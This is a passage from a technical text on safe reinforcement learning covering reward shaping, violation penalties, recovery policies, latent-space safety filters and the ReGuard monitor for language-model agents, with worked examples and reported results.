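An agent can also learn to return to safety without a new Bellman equation. *Reward shaping* adds a term to the reward without changing the learning algorithm. Some shaping terms affect only how fast the agent learns, while others change which behaviour is best. A designer can also train a separate recovery policy that takes over when the task policy leads the agent into danger.

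### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Potential-based shaping gives every state a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and adds this term to the reward at each step:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose a drone above its height limit needs two steps to descend. The designer sets Φ to minus the number of steps needed to return, so it is −2 at the start, −1 after one step down and 0 below the limit. Before descending, the drone can spend one step taking a photo that earns a reward of 1. All other rewards are zero, and γ is 0.9.

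| Behaviour | Added reward at each step | Discounted sum |
|---|---|---|
| Descend at once | 1.1, 1 | 1.1 + 0.9 = 2 |
| Take the photo, then descend | 0.2, 1.1, 1 | 0.2 + 0.99 + 0.81 = 2 |
| Never descend | 0.2 forever | 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2 |

The sum is the same in every case because the γΦ(s′) of one step cancels the −Φ(s) of the next, leaving only −Φ of the first state, which the drone cannot change. Taking the photo first is therefore still best. The shaping term can speed up learning, since a step down immediately earns 1.1 while hovering earns 0.2, but it cannot make the best policy return sooner. Ng, Harada and Russell published this result in 1999. The cancellation requires finite potentials and the same γ in the shaping term as in the agent's objective.

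An agent may still fail to find the best policy. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) tested two potential-based schemes in a grid world where the agent had to obey a rule about sequences of events, and a 22-state automaton tracked its progress toward breaking that rule. One scheme added a cost for moving closer to a violation in the automaton. The other favoured a quick return to the automaton's starting state.

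With the first scheme, learning became slightly unstable in RECREG, which trains a separate backup policy, and the final result was worse. A method that combines reward and cost through a fixed penalty weight did much worse. It collapsed to the safest possible policy and earned no reward. The second scheme improved both methods. But it gives violating states an infinite potential, and the cancellation argument holds only for finite potentials, so part of the improvement may come from an extra penalty on violations. Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that even subtle changes in cost can upset the balance between task performance and safety in penalty-based methods.

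### Penalties for each step outside

To make the best policy bring the drone back within its limit sooner, the designer can subtract a penalty β from the reward for every step that the drone starts above the limit. The total discounted penalty is then β(1 + 0.9) = 1.9β if the drone descends at once, and β(1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = 2.71β if it takes the photo first, which adds a reward of 1. Taking the photo first gives a higher total only if β is below 1/0.81, or about 1.23, so with a penalty of 2 the best policy skips the photo.

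A penalty that is too low makes the agent reckless, because it breaks the limit whenever doing so earns more than the penalty. A per-step penalty that is too high relative to the crash penalty can also make it reckless. Suppose recovering takes ten steps with a penalty of 1 each, for a discounted total of about 6.5 with γ = 0.9. If a crash carries a penalty of 5 and ends the episode at once, the agent loses less by crashing than by recovering. Doubling the per-step penalty makes this worse, because it raises the total penalty for recovering to about 13.

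Too high a penalty can also stop the agent from attempting the task. Suppose delivering a parcel earns 10 and a skilled drone has a 5% chance of violating the limit for one step on the way. The delivery is worthwhile for any penalty below 200. But a drone that is still learning might violate the limit on half of its attempts, so any penalty above 20 makes staying on the ground the better choice, and the drone may never practise enough to become skilled.

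### Penalising violations before they happen

RADPO, which Simsir, Demiray and Oguz (2026), in *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization*, introduced in October, adds a penalty that starts before the agent has violated anything. It learns the discounted yes-or-no value described earlier, but for the agent's current policy:

V_reach(s) = E[γ_cᵗ]

where t is the number of steps until the first violation. An episode without a violation counts as zero. With γ_c = 0.9, as in the experiments, V_reach is 0.9 if a violation is certain at the next step and 0.35 if it is certain in ten steps. If there is only an even chance of a violation in ten steps, V_reach is 0.17. The penalty therefore grows as a violation becomes likelier or nearer. The task policy learns from the reward

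r − β · λ · V_reach(s′)

In a state that already violates the constraint, V_reach is 1. The agent receives the full penalty βλ for each step it stays there, as in the drone example, which encourages it to leave quickly. The penalty is smaller near the boundary of the violating region but still discourages staying there. This penalty changes the best policy because no second term cancels it at the next step.

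The weight β is fixed, while λ adapts to the violation budget much as a Lagrange multiplier would. λ needs to adapt because V_reach covers only the first violation, not how many follow. Applying V_reach at every step partly compensates for this. Simsir and colleagues prove that, with exact values, the discounted sum of V_reach is at least the discounted number of future violating steps. With their settings, the sum is at most 11 times that number.

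Because V_reach describes the current policy, a high value may mean only that the agent is still unskilled. The network also learns partly from data recorded under older policies, and Simsir and colleagues do not treat its output as a safety certificate.

Simsir and colleagues tested RADPO on ten simulated tasks with six random seeds and a budget of 25 violating steps per episode. In the two tasks where a robot circles between walls, RADPO had a higher average reward and fewer violations than all five comparison methods, including RESPO. It also earned the most reward in the two tasks where a robot drives past hazards to a goal. The other six tasks imposed speed limits. Other methods did better on the ant and hopper tasks, and none beat RADPO on both reward and violations in the remaining four. They expect RADPO to help most when an agent can anticipate a violation and avoid it, as with an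 obstacle.

The weight β still needed tuning for each task, even though λ was adjusted automatically. When β was too high on one of the navigation tasks, the agent failed to learn the task. Agents trained on reward alone generally had severe violations. The chosen β ranged from 0.025 for a swimming robot to 2.4 for a humanoid, almost a hundredfold difference.

### Separate policies for the task and for recovery

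Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, avoid combining task and safety in a single reward by training two policies. The task policy maximises reward, and the recovery policy reduces the risk of a violation. Earlier work had trained a second policy to bring a robot back to its starting state. Recovery RL only has to reach a nearby safe state, which is usually easier. It works as follows:

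1. Collect examples of violations, for instance under human supervision. Use them to train a safety critic, which estimates the discounted probability of a future violation, and a first version of the recovery policy.
2. At each step, use the critic as a least restrictive filter. If its estimate for the task policy's proposed action exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy chooses the action instead.
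3. Update the critic and the recovery policy with what the robot actually did.
4. Update the task policy as if the robot had carried out the action it proposed.

The relabelling in the last step keeps the task policy from repeating useless proposals. Suppose the task policy proposes driving into a wall, and the recovery policy backs the robot away instead. Recording the proposed action, "drive forward", lets the task policy learn that this proposal gets the robot no closer to the goal. If the executed action, "back away", were recorded instead, the task policy would learn nothing about its own proposal and might keep making it.

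Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with five methods that optimise task performance and safety jointly. They report that Recovery RL traded off task successes against safety violations 2 to 20 times more efficiently in six simulated settings, and three times more efficiently on a physical robot avoiding obstacles using camera images. In one simulated task, the robot learned to nudge a block away from its neighbours before grasping it, to keep the others from toppling.

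Goodall and Belardinelli object that the critic evaluates the two policies acting together. If the task policy is unsafe, the critic may rate a state as dangerous even though the recovery policy could handle it, and the robot then switches to recovery unnecessarily. Their critic evaluates the backup policy alone. They also give every rejected action a value of zero, which makes the task policy less likely to propose it again.

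### When the two policies work against each other

*Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yuan and Ren, 2023) describes how a robot with two policies can get stuck. If its goal is directly behind an obstacle, the task policy drives it toward the goal, and the recovery policy drives it back when it gets too close to the obstacle. The robot then keeps moving back and forth, sometimes even after training has converged.

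Their remedy is an auxiliary reward that pays the task policy for agreeing with the recovery policy in risky states:

b = α · f(risk) · (a · a_rec)

Here α scales the reward, and f rises from near 0 in safe situations to 1 in risky ones. The last factor, the dot product of the task policy's proposed action and the recovery policy's action, is positive if the two actions point in similar directions and negative if they point in opposite ones.

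Suppose α and f are both 1 and the recovery action is to drive straight back at a speed of 1. Proposing to drive forward at the same speed then earns −1, sideways earns 0, and back earns +1, so going around the obstacle is now better than pushing toward it. Far from any obstacle, f is close to zero and the task reward determines what the robot does.

Unlike a potential-based term, this reward changes the best policy. An agent might also exploit the reward by repeatedly entering risky states and then matching the recovery policy's actions.

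Wang and colleagues found no sign of extra risk-taking. They trained robots on a simulated navigation task, then switched off the recovery policy to see what the task policy had learned. The table gives averages over ten runs for two versions of f.

| Training method | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No safety measures | 22.1 | 15.8 |
| Recovery policy | 23.7 | 8.0 |
| Recovery policy and auxiliary reward, sigmoid f | 22.2 | 4.3 |
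| Recovery policy and auxiliary reward, Gaussian f | 22.6 | 5.8 |

The auxiliary reward reduced the cost by 46% or 28%, depending on f, but also reduced the task reward by about 5%. The task policy had therefore learned some of the recovery behaviour itself. But the auxiliary reward could not replace the recovery policy during training. When Wang and colleagues kept the auxiliary reward and removed the overrides, the robot became safer only gradually and had more violations during training.

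### Learning from episodes with two policies

Recovery policies cause a different problem for *on-policy* algorithms such as PPO, which learn from data generated by the current policy. If the recovery policy chose some of the actions, treating them as the task policy's choices biases the update. The standard correction weights each action by the ratio of its probabilities under the two policies, but this ratio is undefined for continuous actions when the recovery policy is deterministic, as many are.

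In *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, July 2026), the task policy acts while the robot's height and tilt are within a set distance of an upright pose. Outside this region, a fixed recovery policy, trained in advance, brings the robot back. The region grows during training, so the task policy gradually takes on more difficult states.

SafeExplorer leaves the recovery policy's actions out of the policy update, but bases the update on the result of the whole episode, including the recovery steps. Suppose the task policy acts at steps 1, 2 and 5, and the recovery policy acts at steps 3 and 4. The update changes only the probabilities of the actions at steps 1, 2 and 5. If the action at step 2 led to a fall during recovery, the update makes that action less likely.

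This gives an unbiased gradient for the combined performance of the two policies. The recovery policy is fixed, so its action probabilities in any given state do not depend on the task policy and contribute nothing to the gradient. PPO updates still involve the algorithm's usual approximations.

In training, the robot earns no task reward during recovery. If the recovery takes k steps, the value of resuming the task afterward is multiplied by γᵏ, so longer recoveries reduce the return more. The task policy also learns to imitate the recovery policy's actions, but only from recoveries that succeeded, so that it doesn't copy actions that ended in a fall.

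In simulation, SafeExplorer had 255 times fewer training falls than standard PPO on the half-cheetah, 43 times fewer on the four-legged Ant and 21 times fewer on a Unitree Go1 robot, with final reward as high or higher. Daneshmand and colleagues ran ten seeds for each robot. The counts exclude any falls while training the recovery policy, which the comparison assumes is already available.

The Ant had the weakest recovery policy, partly because its training had penalised strong corrections. On this robot, 8.7% of recovery attempts ended in a fall, more than 40 times the rate on the half-cheetah. SafeExplorer still reached the 2,250 reward required for success with all ten seeds, while the five comparison methods never did. A version that included the recovery steps in the update succeeded with only two seeds. Removing the imitation term lowered the Ant's final reward by 2,524 points, more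 than the success threshold itself.

The five comparison methods included versions of Recovery RL and of another recovery-based method for legged robots. Daneshmand and colleagues adapted both to PPO so that only the treatment of recovery steps would differ. The result shows that relabelling works poorly with PPO when recovery is unreliable. It is weaker evidence about the original Recovery RL, which uses an off-policy algorithm for which relabelling is consistent.

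### Returning to states that an existing policy can handle

A carmaker with a driving policy that already works well may not want to retrain it. In November 2026, Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, proposed leaving the original policy frozen and learning only a correction. The method has four steps:

1. Find the states from which the original policy would stay safe forever if nothing disturbed the car. This *home set*, as it will be called here, can be much smaller than the safe set.
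2. Find the *recoverable states*, those outside the home set from which some sequence of actions leads back to it without failure.
3. For these states, learn a correction to the original policy's output that brings the car back as quickly as possible.
4. On the road, apply the correction when the car enters a recoverable state and remove it when the car is back in the home set.

The second and third steps use a value G(s), which is 1 in the home set and 0 in the failure set. In every other state,

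G(s) = β · max over a of G(s′)

where β is a discount factor. If the fastest safe return takes T steps, G is βᵀ. With β = 0.99, it is 0.95 for a state five steps away and 0.82 for one twenty steps away. G is positive exactly when the car can return, and the action with the highest next value starts the fastest return. The severity of a violation plays no role. The backup is a contraction, and with exact computation its discounting never makes a recoverable state look unrecoverable.

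Guan and Li prove that the car stays safe if every disturbance leaves it in either the home set or a recoverable state. The proof assumes that each action has only one possible outcome and that both sets are known exactly, but in practice neural networks estimate the sets. The correction switches on when the estimated safety of the original policy falls below 0.3 and the estimate of G is at least 0.1. It stays on until the safety estimate rises above 0.9, which helps prevent rapid switching.

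In one test scenario, based on a recorded drive, the original policy slowed for a red light and collided with a vehicle entering from the side. The correction made the car speed up in three short bursts, so it passed before the other vehicle reached it. Removing either of the first two bursts led to a collision. A rule that always brakes in an emergency would not have produced this maneuver.

Guan and Li then ran 1,708 simulated scenarios from nuPlan, a collection of recorded urban driving. The original policy collided or left the road in 244 of them. They also compared their method with ordinary reinforcement learning that updated all of the original policy's parameters.

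| Policy | Unsafe scenarios repaired | Safe scenarios still safe | Unsafe scenarios in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 1,464 of 1,464 | 244 |
| With learned correction | 117 of 244 | 1,451 of 1,464 | 140 |
| Retrained by ordinary reinforcement learning | 111 of 244 | 871 of 1,464 | 726 |

The correction repaired 48% of the unsafe scenarios but made 13 safe ones unsafe, so the number of unsafe scenarios fell by 43%. In scenarios that were already safe, it was active only 1.2% of the time, and average scores for comfort, efficiency and compliance with traffic rules changed by less than half a point out of 100.

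Standard retraining fixed almost as many scenarios as the correction did, but it made the policy so much worse at ordinary driving that the total number of unsafe scenarios tripled. However, both methods trained only on scenarios in which the original policy had failed. That suits a correction that is usually inactive, but it gave the retrained policy no examples of the driving it was supposed to preserve. Including ordinary scenarios in the training might have narrowed the gap between the two methods.

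The correction did not repair 127 of the original 244 unsafe scenarios. In some, the car may have had no way back to its home set. In others, the networks may have misjudged the state or learned a poor correction. The totals do not separate these causes, so they do not show how many more scenarios a better correction could repair.

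## Safety values for images and language-model agents

Most of the methods so far need someone to write down the state and the safety margin. When a robot lifts an open bag of sweets, the full state would include every sweet and every fold of the bag, and there is no obvious way to measure how close the bag is to spilling. But people can easily recognise a spill in a camera image, and a learning algorithm can start from those judgements.

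### Learning the state and the margin from recordings

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a *latent safety filter* in four steps:

1. Train a *world model* on recorded observations and actions. Its encoder compresses each observation, such as a camera image, into a list of numbers z, the *latent state*. Another part predicts the next latent state from z and an action.
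2. Label the recorded images in which a failure is visible. Train a classifier to give latent states from these images a negative margin g(z) and all others a positive one.
3. Learn the safety value of each latent state with the discounted safety Bellman equation, averaging over the next latent states that the model predicts.
4. At run time, apply a least restrictive filter to the latent state that the model predicts after the task policy's action.

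The robot causes no new failures while it learns the safety value, because it practices only inside the model. In the first test, each practice run started from a real recorded observation and lasted only 25 steps, since prediction errors build up.

That test used a simulated car that had to steer around a disc, a problem small enough to solve exactly on a grid. The latent filter received images and the car's heading. It classified 1.4% of the doomed states as safe, compared with 5.0% for a network that received the exact state and margin. It also rejected more of the safe states, 2.7% compared with 1.0%. Learning from images therefore reduced accuracy little here, but the 2,000 training recordings covered this small world well. When Nakamura and colleagues removed all right turns from the recordings, the filter classified states that required a right turn as unsafe.

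In the second test, a simulated robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. It could touch, push and tilt the red blocks, so a rule against collisions would not describe the task. In one recorded failure, the safety value was already negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, but the classifier did not detect the failure until step 28, when they had fallen.

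The table gives results from 50 runs. The risk filter used the same world model and classifier, but learned a discounted probability of failure.

| Controller | Lifted safely | Red block fell | Not finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy alone | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Risk filter, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Risk filter, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

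A real robot arm then picked up an open bag of Skittles. The 1,300 training recordings consisted of 1,000 random movements, 150 pickups without a spill and 150 with one. The task policy had learned from demonstrations with a sealed bag, so it lifted the open bag by the wrong end. It spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills were a single sweet. The filter did not hinder a better task policy, which lost one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter.

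### Situations missing from the recordings

The filter also worked when Nakamura and colleagues replaced the red Skittles bag with a green or purple one, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bags, which are stiffer. The encoder probably recognised them as similar objects, but the world model had never learned how they move.

A world model can even predict a safe outcome for a dangerous action. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows a simulated car driving into a forbidden area that it never entered in the recorded data. The model predicts that the car will next be in a safe place, so the safety backup learns that entering the area is harmless.

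Their method, UNISafe, treats unfamiliar situations as failures. Several networks learn to predict the next latent state. They tend to agree where there are many recordings and disagree where there are few. If u is their disagreement, ε a threshold and κ a scaling factor, the new margin is

min{ g(z), κ · (ε − u) }

It is negative if a failure is visible or if u exceeds ε, so the same backup now steers away from both. Seo and colleagues choose ε from held-out recordings, so that u seldom exceeds it in familiar situations. In a test where no recording contained a failure, the filter recognised 95% of the unsafe states, but only 43% when they raised ε by 0.3.

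The disagreement measure, u, leaves out randomness that all the networks predict. For example, u stays low if a block is equally likely to fall left or right and every network predicts those odds. In 1,000 simulated attempts to pull the middle block from a stack of three, the task policy failed 41% of the time, the original latent filter 30% and UNISafe 20%. A version that counted all uncertainty failed 18% of the time but left 28% of attempts unfinished, compared with 8% for UNISafe.

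### Predictions that are confident but wrong

Networks trained on the same recordings can all make similar wrong predictions. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, show this with a car that crosses a slippery area, where it moves 1.5 times as fast as it did in the recordings. The networks' disagreement stays low everywhere, and the car controlled by UNISafe hits an obstacle.

Cao and Bansal instead measure the error directly. After each step, their filter compares the predicted latent state with the one the encoder computes from the new image. It uses the sizes of past errors to set a radius, then finds the lowest safety value within that radius of the next prediction. If the model has been accurate, the radius is small and the filter rarely intervenes. In the slippery area, the errors grow, the lowest value drops, and the filter turns the car away in time. The radius has an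 upper limit because a wide search would include latent states that don't correspond to anything real.

They report significantly fewer failures than with earlier latent filters, both in simulation and on hardware. The filter starts with the largest allowed radius, but once the radius has shrunk, it can widen again only after a bad prediction. That is too late if the first bad prediction makes failure unavoidable.

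### Margins that jump at the boundary

A classifier's margin is a poor measure of how close a failure is. It might be near +1 for every image without a failure and near −1 for every image with one. For the car approaching a wall at 10 m/s, the undiscounted safety value would then be +1 at both 50 m and 10.1 m, but −1 at 9.9 m. The value doesn't fall until the car can no longer stop, so a barrier filter acts like a least restrictive filter and brakes at the last moment.

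Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, prove how the margin's steepness limits that of the discounted safety value. If the margin changes by at most L per unit of distance between states, the safety value changes by at most

L · max{ 1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γL_f) }

where L_f is the most by which one step can multiply the distance between two states under the same action. With γ = 0.99 and L_f = 1.005, the value can be about twice as steep as the margin. The proof requires γL_f < 1, so at this γ a step may increase distances by no more than about 1%. A gentle margin then guarantees a gentle value. The bound does not show that a steep margin always produces a steep value, but a grid solution for a simulated car had this problem.

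They add a penalty on steep slopes to the classifier's training, which makes the margin change gradually without extra labels. They also add the task policy's actions to the critic's training data. The critic normally learns from the safety policy's actions, which might never include grasping the bag, so its ratings of the task policy's actions are unreliable. The added data corrects this, though the filter may then work less well with other task policies. A real robot arm safely completed 80% of tasks with the new barrier filter, compared with 38% with a switching filter.

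### Safe actions that the filter refuses

An encoder trained to make predictions may discard a detail that determines whether an action is safe. A safe and an unsafe situation may then have the same latent state, so a filter has to accept the action in both or refuse it in both. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measure how many safe actions this forces a filter to refuse. They sort recorded steps into cells with similar latent states and actions. The *overlap* is the share of safe steps whose cell also contains an unsafe one.

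For example, suppose 100 safe and 21 unsafe steps fall into three cells:

| Cell | Safe steps | Unsafe steps |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 1 |
| C | 10 | 20 |

A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no unsafe step has to refuse cells B and C. It therefore refuses the overlap, 40 of the 100 safe steps. A real filter can make finer distinctions, and the overlap depends on the cell size. If every step had its own cell, the overlap would be zero, so a comparison of encoders must use the same resolution for all of them.

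Mootz and colleagues compared three designs on a navigation task with camera images: a safety classifier added to a finished world model, a world model trained partly on safety labels, and a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. They calibrated all three to the same limit on accepting unsafe actions. The separate encoder had the lowest overlap, rejected the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals. However, no encoder can recover information missing from the observations.

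### An adversary that changes the predictions

When a robot slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate, the result depends on how oily the spatula is, which the cameras may not show. The latent safety backup averages over the predicted outcomes, so a good outcome can cancel out a bad one. Training against a disturbance player would avoid this, but the designer would have to limit the player, or it could make every predicted outcome a dropped egg. That limit is hard to set because the numbers in a latent state have no physical units, unlike a push, which can be limited in newtons.

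Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, take this limit from data. In their method, LUCID, the world model predicts a probability distribution over next latent states, and the disturbance player shifts this distribution to lower the safety value. It has to respect two limits:

- The shifted distribution must stay close to the original one. The measure of closeness is the KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions.
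- The resulting latent states must look familiar to a detector trained on the recordings.

Seo and Bajcsy set both limits using held-out recordings. For the KL limit, they measure how far the model's predictions were from what happened. In the car tests, they set each limit so that a new recording has at least a 99% chance of staying within it from start to finish. The safety policy and the disturbance player then train against each other inside the world model, with penalties when the player exceeds a limit.

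The table shows results for a simulated car that drifts unpredictably by up to 0.3 m/s in each direction. The last column covers 1,000 filtered runs, half of them with planned actions that would fail under the worst drift.

| Method | Doomed states judged safe | Safe states judged unsafe | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average predicted outcome | 33.7% | 0.0% | 21.8% |
| Worst of ten sampled outcomes | 1.7% | 16.2% | 3.4% |
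| LUCID | 6.6% | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| LUCID, half the KL limit | 27.1% | 0.1% | – |
| LUCID, twice the KL limit | 0.7% | 73.3% | – |
| LUCID without the detector | 0.0% | 75.9% | – |

The method depends on getting the range right. Doubling the KL limit or removing the detector lets the player produce impossible failures, and the filter rejects most safe states.

In a larger simulation, a robot arm had to tilt one block so that another slid off it onto a third. The sliding block's mass, friction and bounciness varied from run to run. For one task policy, LUCID reduced failures from 54% to 19% and raised successes from 44% to 73%, while a filter based on average outcomes barely changed either rate.

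Seo and Bajcsy also replayed 100 successful human-controlled runs under 20 different physical settings. With LUCID, 77 of the runs did not fail under any setting, compared with 11 for the average-outcome filter. But in this test, LUCID mostly turned failures into unfinished tasks. The success rate was only 34%, about the same as without a filter, because 55% of the replays ended without success or failure.

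With the real egg, LUCID's safety filter reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%. In another test, the robot compared eight possible action sequences at a time and chose the one with the best outcome under the disturbance player's predictions, which raised its success rate from 35% to 70%. The player can produce only outcomes that the world model has learned to represent, so the recordings still have to include rare failures.

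### ReGuard: safety values for language-model agents

A language-model agent writes text that has consequences, for instance when it clicks on a web page or gives advice. Most safety checks for such agents classify the text and block it if it looks harmful. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) instead train a monitor, ReGuard, on what happens after the agent acts. The table shows how two of their tasks fit the framework.

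| Part | Driving | Shopping |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent receives | Text giving the positions of the car, obstacles and road edges | Text of the shopping-cart page |
| Action | Steer left, right or straight | Click on a page element |
| Safety margin | Distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge | Budget minus cart total |
| Failure | Collision or leaving the road | Going over budget |

ReGuard is a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model with about a billion parameters. The model scores every possible next *token* (a word or part of a word). ReGuard treats these scores as Q-values and trains them with the discounted safety Bellman equation. The driving version also includes a target to reach. The highest score is the monitor's estimate of whether the agent can stay safe, and the token with that score is the fallback action. Training the network therefore improves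 both the monitor and the fallback policy.

For longer answers, each token counts as an action, but the world changes only after the last one. Earlier tokens keep the previous margin, and the algorithm applies no discount between tokens. ReGuard also chooses only among the original model's most likely tokens, since unrestricted training can produce gibberish. The usual remedy, a penalty for moving away from the original model, would change the Q-values, so their sign would no longer separate safe from unsafe.

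### Why correcting an action can be better than stopping

A moving car can't safely stop responding, and a shopping agent can't fix an over-budget cart by doing nothing. Pandya and colleagues compared ReGuard with a monitor modelled on LlamaGuard, an existing safety classifier. They trained the monitor to predict whether the next step would fail. In the driving simulation, it ended the run whenever it detected danger. It had the lowest failure rate because runs ended before the car crashed, but no more cars reached the goal than without the monitor.

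Adding a separately trained fallback policy to this monitor hardly helped, because the warnings came too late. For the car that needs 10 m to stop, a monitor that looks one step ahead gives its first warning about 1 m from the wall. ReGuard's monitor learns which states its own fallback policy can handle, so it can intervene in time.

The next table shows how well different models drove when they chose every action themselves.

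| Controller | Reached goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Small network with the exact state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Llama 1B, trained on a language model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |
| Llama 70B | 22.8% | 76.8% |

The last three models were not trained on this task, so the comparison mainly shows the value of learning from outcomes. Another version of Llama 1B, trained to copy the actions of the network that receives the exact state, reached the goal in 81.9% of runs, so a small model reading text can evidently drive this car if its training signal is accurate.

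ReGuard's monitor was less reliable than its driving. When the fallback policy failed after a proposed action, the monitor had judged that action safe 44% of the time. Pandya and colleagues conclude that the monitor overestimates the fallback policy's ability to recover.

In the shopping task, the agent could remove up to five items to bring the cart under $50. ReGuard and GPT-4o, which had no special training, each succeeded from seven of eight starting carts. The original Llama 1B succeeded from five.

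In a third task, ReGuard gave steering advice in full sentences to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that simulated a driver. ReGuard intervened in 62% of steps and raised the share of cars that reached the goal from 44.9% to 64.2%. With a driver that followed only urgent advice, the share rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. ReGuard's instructions included the correct steering choice, so the test measured only how well it could persuade the driver.

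The models that ReGuard protected were small, and GPT-5 ran with minimal thinking. More capable models may need less help with tasks this simple, as GPT-4o's shopping result suggests.

### What is harder to supply for language

The safety backup works with text, but it needs a numerical margin. In driving and shopping, simple arithmetic gives that margin. If an agent must not mislead a user or reveal private information, there is no obvious way to measure its distance to failure. People could label examples and train a classifier, as with spilled sweets, but the classifier's margin might again jump at the boundary. People would also probably disagree more often about whether advice is misleading than about whether a bag has spilled.

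The range of disturbances is also harder to define. ReGuard has no disturbance player, and its simulated driver had only two personalities. For a language-model agent, the disturbance may be anything a user writes or a web page contains. LUCID takes its range from robot recordings, but a range taken from past conversations would be reliable only for similar conversations.

Anyone would count a toppled block as a failure, but whether a purchase is acceptable depends on the buyer, who may change their mind halfway through. Pandya and colleagues trained ReGuard for fixed definitions of failure and left changing definitions to future work. Their method also needs a simulator that computes the real consequences of each action. A driving simulator can compute the distance to an obstacle after every step, but no comparable simulator exists for the consequences of financial advice that a user follows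 for years.

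## What guarantees survive learning

If the undiscounted safety Bellman equation is solved exactly for a system without randomness, an agent that starts in a state with a safety value of zero or more and always picks the action with the highest value will never fail. This is because the best next state always has a value of at least zero too. Each change made to apply this equation to a working robot removes an assumption that the proof relies on.

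### Which assumptions disappear

The first change, discounting, makes the solution too optimistic, so a positive value no longer proves that the agent can stay safe. A negative value still proves that failure is unavoidable.

Next, we replace the exact solution with a table of estimates learned from samples, so the agent no longer needs a model of the system. Q-learning in a finite table converges to the discounted solution with probability one if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks suitably. Trying every action includes driving into the wall many times. This guarantee holds only in the limit of endless training, so any particular estimate may still be wrong after a million steps.

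When a neural network replaces the table, updating the estimate for one state changes the estimates for others, and the convergence proof no longer applies. Ganai and colleagues point to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data ruins what the network had learned about earlier states. The estimates can be too high or too low, so even a negative value proves nothing. λ-Reachability's false-safe errors on the real humanoid show how large the remaining error can be.

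The proof also assumes that the agent takes the best action, which a trained policy only approximates. A car 10.1 m from the wall at 10 m/s has a safety value of +0.1, because it can stop in 10 m by braking at 5 m/s². If its learned policy brakes at 4.9 m/s², it needs 10.2 m and hits the wall, even though the value was correct. The convergence theorems for JointSAC likewise cover finite tables, not the networks in its experiments.

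Finally, the real robot may face conditions that were missing from the simulator, such as worn brakes, a delayed camera or an icy road. A proof about the simulated system applies to the real one only if the assumed range of disturbances includes these differences.

### How a small residual can hide a large error

Some of the lost guarantee can be recovered by measuring how well the network satisfies its own equation. Let V* be the exact solution of the discounted equation and V̂ the network's estimate. Applying one exact backup to V̂ gives a new estimate, TV̂. The *Bellman residual* ρ is the largest difference between V̂ and TV̂ in any state. Let D be the largest difference between V̂ and V*. The contraction bound quoted earlier limits D, and its proof takes four steps:

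1. In any state, split the error into two parts: V̂ − V* = (V̂ − TV̂) + (TV̂ − V*).
2. The first part is at most ρ in size, by the definition of the residual.
3. A backup leaves the exact solution unchanged, so the second part equals TV̂ − TV*. Because the backup is a contraction, this is at most γD.
4. Together, D ≤ ρ + γD, and therefore D ≤ ρ/(1 − γ).

If margins are in metres and γ = 0.99, a network that satisfies the safety Bellman equation to within a centimetre everywhere (a residual of 0.01) can have an error as large as a metre.

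The error can be this large. Suppose the network's values are all 1 too high in a group of states where the next state's value, not the present margin, determines the minimum. The backup multiplies the next state's error by 0.99, so the new estimate is 0.99 too high and differs from the old one by only 0.01. Each estimate looks consistent because the next state's estimate is wrong by almost the same amount.

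Where the current margin is the minimum, the residual equals the full error in the value estimate, because the margin is measured. Errors therefore build up with the number of steps before such a state. If every step adds a residual of 0.01 in the same direction and γ = 0.99, the error is about 0.10 ten steps before the worst moment and 0.50 at 69 steps before it.

The discount that reduces bias also weakens this bound. The last column of the table repeats the earlier example, in which the margin stays at 1 and then drops permanently to −1.

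| γ | Largest error for a residual of 0.01 | Residual needed to keep the error below 0.1 | Failure looks avoidable from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 7 steps ahead |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.001 | 69 steps ahead |
| 0.999 | 10 | 0.0001 | 693 steps ahead |

The residual bound limits only the distance to the discounted solution, which is itself above the true safety value. A threshold meant to exclude every doomed state must therefore cover the sum of both errors.

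A stronger contraction gives a tighter error bound for the same residual. With λ-Reachability's factor of about 0.50, a residual of 0.01 limits the error to about 0.02. But this residual is harder to compute than one for a single-step backup, because it compares the network with an average over all the random futures and look-ahead lengths in the multi-step backup.

### A residual measured on samples

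The ρ in the proof is the largest residual in any state, while training minimises an average over states in the data. Suppose the residual is 0.001 in 9,999 out of 10,000 samples and 5 in the remaining one. The average is only 0.0015, but the bound uses 5, which allows an error of 500 at γ = 0.99. If the data leave out that rare state, the largest measured residual is also 0.001, so the problem can't be detected from the measurements.

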